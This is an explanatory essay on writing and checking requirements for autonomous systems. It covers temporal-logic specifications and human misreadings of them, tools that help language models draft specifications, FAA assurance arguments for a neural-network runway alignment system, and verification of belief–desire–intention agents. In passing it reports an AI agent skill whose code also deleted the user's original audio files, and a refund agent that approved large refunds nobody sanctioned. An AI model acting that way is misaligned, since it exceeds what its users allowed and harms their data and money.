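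They verified the grasping algorithm against the requirements using Dafny, a programming language that comes with a proof tool. They also used the requirements to generate runtime monitors, small programs that check the system as it runs and report when it breaks a requirement.

The researchers ran experiments in simulation and on physical hardware. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report that summarises the study, the monitors could detect faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also exposed model gaps, where requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation did not match what the hardware could do. The researchers could see these gaps because they held the simulated arm and the real one to the same precise requirements.

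A monitor helps much less with the requirement gap. It reports departures from the formula, so a monitor for the original stopping rule would report nothing while the car crept past the bus. FRET would not have removed the loophole either, because "whenever the signal is out, the car is stationary within three seconds" is already clear English, and an exact translation would preserve the mistake in it.

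### Can people tell what a formula permits?

Somebody therefore has to read the formula, or an exact English version of it, and notice what it allows. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

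They then ran the test themselves with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. In a game of capture the flag on a grid, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with a starting position and an STL specification that limited what blue could do. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. They earned more money for more correct answers.

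Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications but missed most of those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan, although the question was about all plans. An inspector would make the same mistake by approving the stopping rule after picturing one car stopping properly behind the bus.

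The researchers presented specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This is less surprising given the school bus example, where the English version has the same loophole as the formula. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). They were also highly confident, about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong.

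This was one artificial game, and everyone was new to it. Even the specialists may rarely check specifications by hand in their usual work. Siu and colleagues do not treat 45% as an estimate of how well people would validate real robots. However, the specifications were shorter than a real robot would need, and the goal was much clearer than "let children cross safely", so there is little reason to expect a real task to be easier.

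Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people check specifications by having them work through examples. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, participants had to decide whether a specification guaranteed that an agent would reach its target within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. One group did only this, a second also steered the agent around the grid to produce paths that the specification allowed, and a third did the same with automatic feedback on their paths. Steering can expose a bad specification, because a single permitted path that loses the game proves the specification invalid. Mean accuracy was 65%, again with a wide spread, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The game was different, so the rise from 45% isn't evidence that people had become better at the task.

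### Where the misunderstandings lie

Both experiments measured whether people reached the right verdict, but a wrong verdict can have many causes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked for specific misconceptions about LTL. They began the work after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake introducing the logic and nobody in the audience pointed it out.

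They used 90 students' answers to find questions that people often got wrong, then gave versions of these questions to three more groups. Most questions were about simple things, such as a panel with red, green and blue lights. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
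| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and every later step depends on how they are written. A verification tool applies whatever formula it receives, whether or not the writer understood it.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Without its G, the stopping rule becomes b → F≤3 v, which applies only to the first moment of the journey. If the signal is not out when the car sets off, the rule places no restriction on the car for the rest of the journey. Many people also forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, which is the difficulty in the jammed signal example. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 made this mistake when reading formulas.

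Others thought that x has to stop being true when y begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tutor based on these misconceptions, compares the two readings using examples such as "no cookie until the homework is done". On the mistaken reading, the child must be eating a cookie at the moment the homework is finished.

Some of the "mistakes" were reasonable. Given "Blue will turn on", the researchers wanted a formula that allowed the blue light to be on already, but some participants wrote one that required it to change from off to on. This is the same choice as whether b is true throughout the signal or only when it appears. The researchers gave such answers a separate label and reworded the questions in the next round.

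Experts made mistakes too. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, surveyed 24 people through a 2023 symposium on a version of LTL for runs that end. About a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong, as were about a fifth of their English descriptions. These figures may overstate how often experts make mistakes, because the questions covered both versions of the logic and only 11 respondents claimed to know the newer, finite-trace version well. Respondents also had just 15 minutes at the event, though more than half finished later. Students on a course devoted to the subject made fewer mistakes, but the mix of questions varied, so the groups can't be ranked.

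These studies used deliberately tricky questions, and most participants had no tools for checking their answers, whereas a working engineer would have some. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using a program called STL Debugger to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations. The program shows what a formula means and generates example behaviours, so the writer can spot differences from the intended meaning and revise the formula. The team reports that the program helped them even though they had backgrounds in logic, but they did not measure how much.

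### Language models that draft specifications

Language models can now write a formal specification in seconds, but the result still needs checking. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that translation by language models needs accurate human supervision because the models make errors. The experiments suggest that this supervision is hard to provide by reading formulas.

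Lahiri (2026), of Microsoft Research, sets out an alternative in *Intent Formalization*. He starts with a request to a coding agent: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or deleting every number that occurs more than once (1, 3, 4). A model will usually pick the first meaning and write neat code for it, and a user who wanted the second may not notice.

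A specification would settle the question, but somebody has to check the specification as well. Lahiri proposes doing so with examples, each consisting of an input and its correct output, and defines two properties:

- A specification is *sound* on a set of examples if it accepts every correct output.
- It is *complete* to the extent that it rejects outputs that somebody has altered to make them wrong.

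Soundness and completeness can both be measured before any code exists. In the school bus example, the original stopping rule is incomplete because it accepts a car that creeps past. If finishing a pass is sometimes acceptable, the rule against all passing is unsound because it rejects a car that was already alongside the bus.

In Lahiri's example of an incomplete specification, GPT-4 had to specify a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Its specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated this "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would meet both conditions. The specification needed "if and only if" where it had "only if", and "reversers only on the ground" had the same gap. An automated check found the error by trying altered outputs. Across all the specifications,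 such checks found five problems that human labellers had missed.

A system called TiCoder generates examples for people to judge. A language model writes several candidate programs and possible tests, and TiCoder looks for inputs for which the candidates give different outputs. It then asks the user a small question, such as whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats. The user answers these questions without reading a specification. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged whether AI-written code was right rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small and used benchmark problems, which are much tidier than most real software.

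Participants in the study by Hurley and colleagues also worked with examples, but had to find the revealing ones themselves. TiCoder finds them, so the user only has to judge them. This may explain why TiCoder helped and the other approach did not, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to temporal logic. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example runs as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in plain language. The method can start from millions of candidate formulas, and each label eliminates those inconsistent with it. This partly answers the earlier objection about the refund agent, whose records fitted two different rules, because one question about a $2,000 refund would be enough to tell the two rules apart.

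### Tests without the user

Asking users takes their time, and they may not be available, so other systems try to manage without them. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, built one called VeriSpecGen. It works in stages:

1. A language model divides the English description into small requirements, each of which a test can check.
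2. For each requirement, it generates correct cases, invalid inputs and wrong outputs, and records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. It writes a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tries to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on every test.
4. If a test fails, the record shows which requirement is to blame, and the model rewrites only that part.
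5. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to invent new ones that break the specification.

In one example, the task is to find the most frequent element in a list, with a rule for ties. In the list 1, 2, both numbers appear once and the rule selects 1, but the first draft also accepted 2. The system traced the failure to the requirement about ties and repaired that clause.

VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications when it used Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Across the models Ye and colleagues tested, it beat the benchmark's standard method by up to 31.8 percentage points. Removing any part of the system made it worse, and the division into small requirements mattered most. Training two smaller models on records of the system's repairs raised their scores on the same benchmark by 15.6 and 18.2 points.

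These are large gains, but the score measures agreement with the benchmark, which may differ from what a user wants. VeriSpecGen gets the expected outputs for its tests by running a reference program, which either comes with the problem or is written by a language model. Ye and colleagues take care not to copy the specification from this program's code, but if a model wrote the program and took "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, the tests would enforce that reading. A user who wanted every copy of a repeated number deleted would then receive a wrong specification that had passed every test.

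*SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) openly makes a similar assumption, that written instructions faithfully reflect what the user wants. It checks "skills", packages of written instructions and code that AI agents load for particular tasks. The system derives one specification from the instructions and another from the code, then compares them. One skill was described as joining audio files into an audiobook, but its code also deleted all the original files, even if the joining had failed. The researchers checked 515 skills and confirmed 763 defects in 239 of them, although about four in ten of the system's warnings were wrong. The method is useful for checking code against stated requirements, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the instructions themselves.

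Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for a correct specification. In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer. A specification can be the oracle for a program, but no written record can settle whether the specification itself is correct. A reference program, a set of tests or another model's opinion is only a further attempt to record what the user wants, and may contain the same error. Comparing the specification with these substitutes can still catch many mistakes, as the empty list shows, but when two records disagree, a person has to decide which is right.

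### Exposing ambiguity and hiding error

The best argument for formalisation is that it forces people to make decisions that ordinary prose lets them avoid. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project to formalise German traffic rules, one of which forbids drivers who pull out to overtake from endangering anyone behind them. The researchers could not write the formula until they had decided what "endangered" meant. Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, similarly turned the "reasonable care" that the law expects of drivers into definite rules on things such as safe distance. Critics then objected that these rules ensure only that the car does not *cause* an accident, when it ought to avoid accidents altogether. They could make such a specific objection only because the rules were more precise than "reasonable care".

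Formalising everything would be a huge task, however. The British Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and the researchers who proved that a model of an uncrewed aircraft obeyed them formalised only three short passages. Sogokon and colleagues do not think formalising the whole document is practical. Making sure that the formulas do not contradict each other is also hard. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* describes checking this efficiently for STL requirements as an important open problem.

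The more serious objection is that people who understand a rule's purpose may be unable to judge its formula. A parent or a bus driver would know at once that a car must not creep past a bus in short bursts, but might well approve G(b → F≤3 v), or even its exact English equivalent. The decision then falls to specialists, who read formulas somewhat better but know less about school buses. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, specialists were also no less confident when they were wrong. A completed proof may make everyone even less inclined to recheck the formula.

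This is a reason not to ask people to approve formulas, but much less of a reason not to write them. The engineers can keep the formula for the machine and show the bus driver short animations of behavior that some candidate formulas allow and others forbid. The driver could reject the creeping car in seconds. But because this method only shows cases where the candidates disagree, the driver will never see that animation if every candidate lets the car creep.

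## Arguing that the requirements themselves are right: the aviation approach

Even after engineers have carefully questioned users and tested formulas, someone has to decide that the requirements are good enough to build to. A regulator who took no part in the discussions will want to know why. Aviation researchers have been working on a way for developers to set out their reasons as an argument that others can examine and challenge.

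### Arguments and assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its top-level claim is broad, for example that an automatic landing system is safe enough for a particular aircraft. The developers support it with narrower claims, such as that the system can find the runway at night. They keep breaking claims down until each one rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or a proof.

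Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, complain that people often confuse the argument with the assurance case. In their usage, an argument gives reasons for a conclusion to convince somebody else. An assurance case is the whole package that a developer submits for approval, which may also contain test results, design documents and much else. A package can therefore contain plenty of evidence without a clear argument that it is enough.

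Aviation has mostly relied on detailed standards instead. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, lists objectives. The developer agrees with the regulator on how to meet them and later shows that it has done so. In their 2025 conference paper *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway call this a checklist approach. They think it works well for mature technology, where people already agree on the objectives. With new technology, the developer also has to propose the objectives and justify them with an argument.

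### Three properties

In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on simplifying approval. The working group that grew out of it produced the three Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) sets out their current form. The group intends the properties to be sufficient, so that a regulator could confidently approve any product that had all three.

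- **Intent:** the defined intended behavior captures the desired behavior accurately and leaves nothing out.
- **Correctness:** in all foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation does what the defined intended behavior requires.
- **Innocuity:** if the defined intended behavior does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

The "desired behavior" consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including any from the safety assessment or regulations. The "defined intended behavior" is the record of these, usually a set of requirements. The "implementation" is the hardware or software that needs approval. An impact is "unacceptable" if it compromises the safety assessment. The group avoided familiar words such as "requirements" and "validation" because people tend to ignore a definition when they think they already know the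 word.

Correctness is close to what earlier sections called verification. Intent is a claim about the requirements themselves, and the developer has to argue for it separately. Holloway points out that a product can meet its requirements exactly and still lack Intent if the requirements record the stakeholders' needs wrongly. Innocuity deals with extras, such as the unused functions of a component designed for another aircraft.

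The group first tried to write fixed criteria for judging whether a product had the properties. Case studies in 2018 showed flaws in the criteria, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead.

### What stakeholders know

Holloway lists two assumptions that developers must state but need not justify. One is that "stakeholders have the knowledge to express the desired behavior".

Intent compares what the stakeholders expressed with what the developers wrote down, so it doesn't cover needs that nobody expressed. The manager, for example, had not thought to require approval for large refunds. If the developers had accurately recorded everything the manager asked for, they could have made a sound argument for Intent, but the agent would still have paid out the money.

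The argument therefore does not show that meeting the expressed needs would serve the purpose. It addresses the part of the requirement gap that arises when people write their needs down, but assumes that no gap existed before then. Holloway also describes the desired behavior, more loosely, as the stakeholders' shared understanding of what they need. That definition would cover more of the purpose, but much of that understanding is tacit, so nobody could show that a record of it was complete.

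The safety assessment offers some protection because analysts may identify a need that the customer forgot, which then becomes part of the desired behavior. But Holloway also assumes, without justification, that the properties do not cover how analysts perform the assessment. Analysts must perform and record an assessment that includes the whole implementation, but other rules have to ensure its quality. Stakeholders are only those who have both an interest in the product and the authority to influence its design. Passengers rarely have that authority, so they depend mainly on the regulations and the safety analysts.

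Holloway defends the assumption about stakeholders by pointing to aviation's record. The industry has long inferred competence from success in following guidelines and regulations, and this has worked. If it stops working, the group can turn the assumption into a condition that developers must meet. This defence is reasonable for equipment that resembles what came before, but weaker for neural networks. Daw and Holloway recommend the properties especially for technologies that lack agreed objectives, and where there are few guidelines, following them is little evidence of competence.

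### A network that lines up an aircraft

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding published attempt to apply the properties to machine learning. It is a research report by engineers at GE companies, published by the FAA in July 2026. It describes a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the middle of the runway just after touchdown and could take over if the pilots were incapacitated. The engineers assign it level A, the design assurance level for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic.

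The researchers built arguments about a hypothetical system. They didn't certify a system or supply the evidence that the arguments would need. When they scored possible examples, they gave no weight to whether verification evidence already existed.

The design has three cameras, on the nose and both wings. Each feeds its own perception unit, in which a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network estimates two numbers from the rest:

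- the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline
- the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline.

A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The network itself exists, and other researchers had trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator, in which a Cessna moved along a single runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. They shrank each image to a grid of 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network simple. On test images, the network's combined squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night.

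### From a requirement to a set of images

The study writes requirements at three levels.

- **System level:** the perception unit must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing.
- **High level:** the network must compute this angle when it receives a filtered image.
- **Low level:** the training data must include altered images that exercise every known, non-adversarial variation in the input that could affect the network's output in foreseeable conditions.

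In conventional software, low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. A neural network has no requirements that detailed, because the training data determine what it does. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety therefore treats the algorithm a network learns from its data as the counterpart of low-level requirements. Paul and colleagues follow the roadmap by writing their low-level requirement about the data.

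They arrived at the requirement for altered images by working backwards from the hazard it is meant to prevent. The safety assessment identified this hazard as a "robustness failure", in which ordinary disturbances missing from the training data, such as noise or a tilted image, lead the network to a wrong answer.

If training data serve as requirements, a gap in the data is also a gap in the requirements. When none of the images shows snow, nobody has specified what the network should do in snow, although it may still produce an answer. Such a gap is hard to spot because a reviewer can't look through 179,327 images as they would read a page of requirements. The low-level requirement doesn't solve this by itself, since "every known variation" covers only what somebody has thought of. Paul and colleagues call it a notional requirement and leave its quality outside the study.

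### The argument for Intent, premise by premise

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on networks that monitor a backup battery, supports the claim of Intent with four premises. The researchers adjusted the arguments for the runway system and left developers to choose the evidence, so the evidence suggested here illustrates what it would take to support each premise.

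1. **The requirements correctly address all the stakeholders' constraints.** Reviewers would match every expressed need to a requirement. The runway study's own examples would fail this review. The system is supposed to find both the angle and the sideways distance, but the written requirements mention only the angle. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline and ten metres to one side of it has an angle of zero, so a unit that reported zero would meet the requirement.
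2. **There is a way to verify the requirements.** Each one would need a test with a clear threshold for passing. "Compute the angle" has no threshold, so a tester cannot tell whether an error of two degrees is acceptable.
3. **The development data contain no malicious inputs.** The runway study extends this to incorrect samples. Developers would need records of where each image came from and checks on its labels. This is fairly easy with a simulator, which knows the aircraft's exact position, and harder with photographs from real landings.
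4. **The component handles unusual inputs correctly.** Testers would feed the filter images unlike those in the training data and check that it rejected them. But they would first have to define "unusual" for images, which Paul and colleagues list as an open question.

The runway version also requires the development data to suit the foreseeable operating conditions. A reviewer would compare the data with a written list of those conditions, and the existing images would fall well short. They show one runway from a camera on the right wing, while the proposed aircraft also has cameras on its nose and left wing. They also show an aircraft already moving along the runway, while the requirements cover the approach.

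These are example requirements and borrowed data, so the failures aren't evidence of faults in a real product. The failures show that the premises can expose mistakes. However, a reviewer can notice the missing sideways distance only because another part of the study mentions it. If nobody had stated that need, the requirements would have matched the stated needs perfectly.

### Two sets of data

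Correctness requires evidence that the finished network meets its requirements, and Paul and colleagues insist that this evidence come from data not used in development. Developers design, train and test the network with one dataset. A logically separate qualification activity then uses a second dataset to check the finished network, once after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute.

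The separation applies to both groups. Developers who know the qualification data may produce a network that does well on those images and poorly elsewhere, and people who qualify the network may judge it differently if they have seen the development data. No finite set of images can cover every combination of light, weather and position. If the qualification data did cover every foreseeable condition, developers could see it without harm, since a network that did well on it would do well everywhere.

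Using separate datasets does not guarantee that either is representative. Both have to reflect the same description of foreseeable operating conditions, which customers, engineers, regulators and others agree on in advance. If that description omits runways with fresh snow at the edges, both datasets may omit them too, and the network could pass qualification without ever processing an image of one. Paul and colleagues list testing efficiently whether a dataset is representative as one of the problems still to solve.

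### Parts that nobody can trace

With ordinary software, an engineer can try to show Innocuity by tracing each part of the program to a requirement and examining whatever is left over. In a neural network, all the neurons contribute to some degree to every output, so engineers generally can't match a group of neurons to a requirement.

The usual check for untested code also becomes useless for neural networks. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the program their tests have run, and a section that no test runs may contain something that shouldn't be there. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single image exercises every neuron, so one test can reach 100% coverage.

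Paul and colleagues therefore approach Innocuity indirectly. Analysts first identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and the developers then write requirements that deal with each one. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable impact, whatever that part is for. In 2023 the researchers called this an "ad-hoc solution" because they had no principled way to identify the parts of a network.

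The weakness of this approach, as with obstacle analysis, is that the list of failure conditions may be incomplete. The runway study names two for the network, robustness failures and inputs unlike the training data, and makes clear that there are others. It also acknowledges that for such systems it is hard to prove mathematically that analysts have found them all.

Dealing with one failure can also cause another. The filter stops the network from producing unreliable estimates from strange images, but the unit then produces no estimate. If that happens in all three units, the aircraft loses its steering data. The study classes this loss as catastrophic, as it does misleading data.

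### Ten cycles of disagreement

The filter cannot catch every mistake. A network may still give a wrong answer on an ordinary image that it never saw in training. Paul and colleagues regard this as normal for a neural network, but such an error could steer the aircraft off the runway. Nothing inside the perception unit can detect the error, because the unit has no information about the runway beyond the image and what it learned in training.

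They solve this by comparing the three units. A further requirement is that the flight management system must announce a failure when the estimates from all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This changed the argument for Innocuity, which in 2023 relied on the component's requirements to deal with every failure condition. Requirements on downstream equipment can now do so as well. The argument only needs to show that these requirements exist and would be sufficient. Engineers verify separately that the other equipment meets them.

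The comparison could catch a fault that affects one camera, such as a dirty lens, if the other two units also differ from each other. It is much less useful if all three networks have learned the same error. Networks trained on the same images might all mistake a long repair in the tarmac for the centreline. Their outputs would then agree, and no alarm would sound.

The wording also has gaps. The estimates are decimal numbers that will almost never match exactly, so someone must decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. If "all three disagree" means that each differs from the other two, then two units that share an error will prevent the alarm. The word "consecutive" creates a loophole like the one that let a car creep past a school bus, because nine cycles of disagreement followed by one of agreement could repeat all the way down the runway without triggering the alarm.

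The requirement doesn't give the length of a cycle either. The simulator recorded one image per second, and at that rate ten cycles would take ten seconds. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres before the alarm. At 20 images per second it would cover 15 metres.

The requirement also does not specify what the aircraft should do after announcing a failure. The study considers one version of the system that a human can override and another with no human supervision. In the unsupervised version, an announcement achieves nothing unless the aircraft then does something safe. Paul and colleagues describe the three units as a simple example, one of several possible ways to catch such errors.

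### Three objections

Some people in aviation consider the properties too abstract to be useful. Wasson and Holloway reply that the properties describe the goals an assurance demonstration should achieve and don't replace standards such as DO-178C. Daw and Holloway add that the properties are deliberately abstract so that they can apply to technologies that existing standards don't cover. They list 14 case studies, including a drone's geofence, an autopilot, several programming tools and five systems that use machine learning.

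The case studies show that engineers can write such arguments for many kinds of product. They are weaker evidence that the arguments lead to good approval decisions. Showing this would require comparing those decisions with how the products later performed. Advocates of the properties also took part in several of the studies. In one of them, on a battery monitor, the developers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because their data were not representative enough. Daw and Holloway count this as a success because the method revealed the problem.

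Another objection, which Holloway admits, is that nobody has demonstrated that the three properties are sufficient. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. Holloway also notes that nobody has proved existing standards sufficient, although they have an impressive record.

The runway system suggests a possible counterexample. Suppose the stakeholders had asked only for the angle, and the safety analysts had also overlooked the sideways distance. The requirement would match everything anyone had expressed, and the network could meet it, but the aircraft could still roll with one wheel on the grass. A defender could fairly answer that these stakeholders lacked the knowledge to express what they wanted, so the case breaks one of the stated assumptions. But then the properties are sufficient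 only if that assumption holds, and no developer has to show that it does.

The remaining objection to assurance cases in general is that developers usually already believe in the product they are arguing for, and they can support every premise without looking for reasons to doubt it. The battery monitor's developers are a modest counterexample because they reported that their argument fell short, but they were doing research and had no product awaiting approval.

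One remedy is to search for "defeaters", which are gaps, weaknesses or counterarguments that would undermine a claim. For example, developers might claim that the qualification images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will land. A defeater might be that none of the images shows runway lights reflected in standing water. The developers would then have to add such images, restrict where the system may operate or explain why reflections don't matter. According to Paul and colleagues, a group led by Späth used defeaters in 2025 to examine arguments about three machine-learning systems.

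Daw and Holloway want people to construct the first arguments for a new technology by hand, partly so that reviewers and regulators can look for defeaters. They warn against automating the work before anyone understands what a sufficient argument looks like. Searching for defeaters makes people look for reasons to doubt an argument, but somebody still has to think of the reflections. Holloway acknowledges that the standard ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and experience, so the quality of a review depends heavily on who the reviewers are and how independent they are of the developer.

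### Where regulators stand

The Overarching Properties are not official guidance. The FAA (2022) expected a research programme that included them to produce "less prescriptive, risk-based guidance". Four years later, Paul and colleagues report that the FAA and NASA are still considering basing an alternative means of compliance on the properties, which would be an accepted way for a developer to show that a product meets the regulations. Their study carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. If regulators adopt the properties, Holloway expects them to be an additional option, so companies that prefer DO-178C could keep using it.

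*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report for the FAA, describes continuing uncertainty about the wider question of how to certify airborne machine learning with confidence. For now, the FAA deals with new cases individually. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it agreed with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. That network is at level D, far below the runway system's level, and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

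European regulators began with general guidance and have been cautious about the most critical uses. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain no items at level A or B. A draft industry standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented in August 2025, has a similar limit. Its first edition would cover supervised learning up to level C, for systems that do not keep learning in service. The runway network doesn't keep learning either, but both limits would exclude it because it is classified at level A.

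## Checking the reasons behind a system's choices

Aviation engineers would gather evidence only about what the runway network does, such as how far its estimates are from the true angle. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* that such evidence is not enough once a system makes its own decisions. Engineers normally ask what software does and when, but with autonomous software they often also need to know why it chose one course of action over another.

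For example, no one could tell from the refund agent's past approvals how it would handle a $2,000 request. Anyone who could read the rule the agent was actually following would know without testing it.

### Reliability and beneficiality

*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into reliability, which means that a system works consistently, and beneficiality, which means that it makes its decisions for the user's benefit. The paper illustrates the difference with the robot in the film *The Terminator*, which is willing to hurt people. People would prefer a robot with such aims to be unreliable. The paper's real-world example is systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows.

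Aircraft certification has rarely had to examine beneficiality, because aircraft have pilots. According to Fisher and colleagues, safety arguments usually assume that a pilot with the right information and controls will try to keep the aircraft safe, and go no further. If the decision-maker is a program with readable goals, engineers can check its intentions instead of assuming they are good, as they must with a pilot.

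### Goals and plans that people can read

This requires a particular kind of program. A belief–desire–intention agent (BDI agent) stores three kinds of information explicitly:

- beliefs, which are its information about itself and its surroundings, and may be incomplete or wrong
- desires, which are its long-term goals
- intentions, which are the goals it is currently pursuing.

The names are metaphors, and nobody claims that the program has a mind.

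A programmer also gives the agent plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of things to do. In one example from Fisher and colleagues, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the agent believes it has money but no food. The agent then adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. An engineer who wants to know why the agent went to the shop can look up the plan, which is a reliable explanation because the computer executes that same plan.

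The agent makes high-level choices, such as whether to divert, and passes them to a conventional control system, which flies the aircraft or steers the car. The agent rarely uses exact sensor readings. Other components report whether a threshold has been crossed, so many of its inputs are yes or no. This makes its choices few enough for a model checker to explore them all. Here the checker runs the agent's own code. Wherever an outside report could be yes or no, the checker follows both branches and tests the property at every step.

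The properties use the temporal logic introduced earlier, with additions such as B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends". Fisher and colleagues express their central demand roughly like this:

**B(x → F bad) → ¬I x**

If the agent believes that doing x will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend to do x. The formula describes only the agent's decision, not what then happens in the world.

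Such checks can expose conflicting intentions. In one example, a broken fuel line pushes a satellite off its path, and the agent has to repair the fault and return. The researchers tried to prove that it would always get back under suitable conditions, but they failed because, if a request to move elsewhere arrived during the repair, the agent could end up trying to go to two places at once.

### An uncrewed aircraft and the rules of the air

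The fullest worked example comes from Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. They built a virtual aircraft controlled by a BDI agent called the Executive, which takes it from the airport ramp through take-off and cruise to landing. They wrote 23 properties for the agent. Eight came from the British Rules of the Air, and the other 15 from interviews with experts about "airmanship", the competent behaviour that pilots expect of each other but that the rules leave out. Airmanship can mean breaking a rule when that is the safest thing to do.

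| Requirement | What the researchers checked | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on | If the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it has begun emergency avoidance | The sensor detects the intruder, and the route planner turns right |
| Do not taxi without permission | If the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance | The planner and flight controls keep to the cleared route |
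| Pay attention to air traffic control | The agent keeps asking its radio subsystem for news | The subsystem passes on any new instruction |
| Check the fuel before taxiing | When the agent orders taxiing, it has a belief about the fuel level | The fuel sensor reports the current level |

The translations cover much less than the requirements. The first does not mention turning right, and its "eventually" has no deadline, so an agent that began to avoid the intruder after the collision would satisfy it. Two other rules, about taking all possible measures to prevent a collision and about not flying dangerously close, became the same formula. The fuel property requires only that the agent has some belief about the level, so an agent that believed the tank was nearly empty and set off anyway would satisfy it. Other parts of the design may prevent these failures, but a reviewer who saw only "verified"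 beside each rule would not know which parts.

The airmanship properties deal more directly with what the agent is trying to do. An aircraft that never left the ramp would break none of the rules in the table, as long as it kept listening to the radio. Webster and colleagues therefore also required the agent to keep the goal of completing its mission until it believed the mission was complete. The requirement "reversers only on the ground" lacked this kind of demand. They acknowledge that the mission property is rather strict, because the agent may not give up even when the mission has become impossible. Another property required the agent to stop trying once it had finished, which they call almost too obvious to state for a human pilot.

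### What the checker and the simulator each found

Most of the properties held at first, but some did not. One that failed required the agent to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level, so that an old reading could not remain in memory with a new one. The checker found a violation in under six minutes. The agent received fuel readings at three points in its mission but deleted them at only two. With two different readings in memory, it might have approved a route for which it had too little fuel. Adding the missing deletion fixed the error, and the full check that confirmed the fix took almost two hours.

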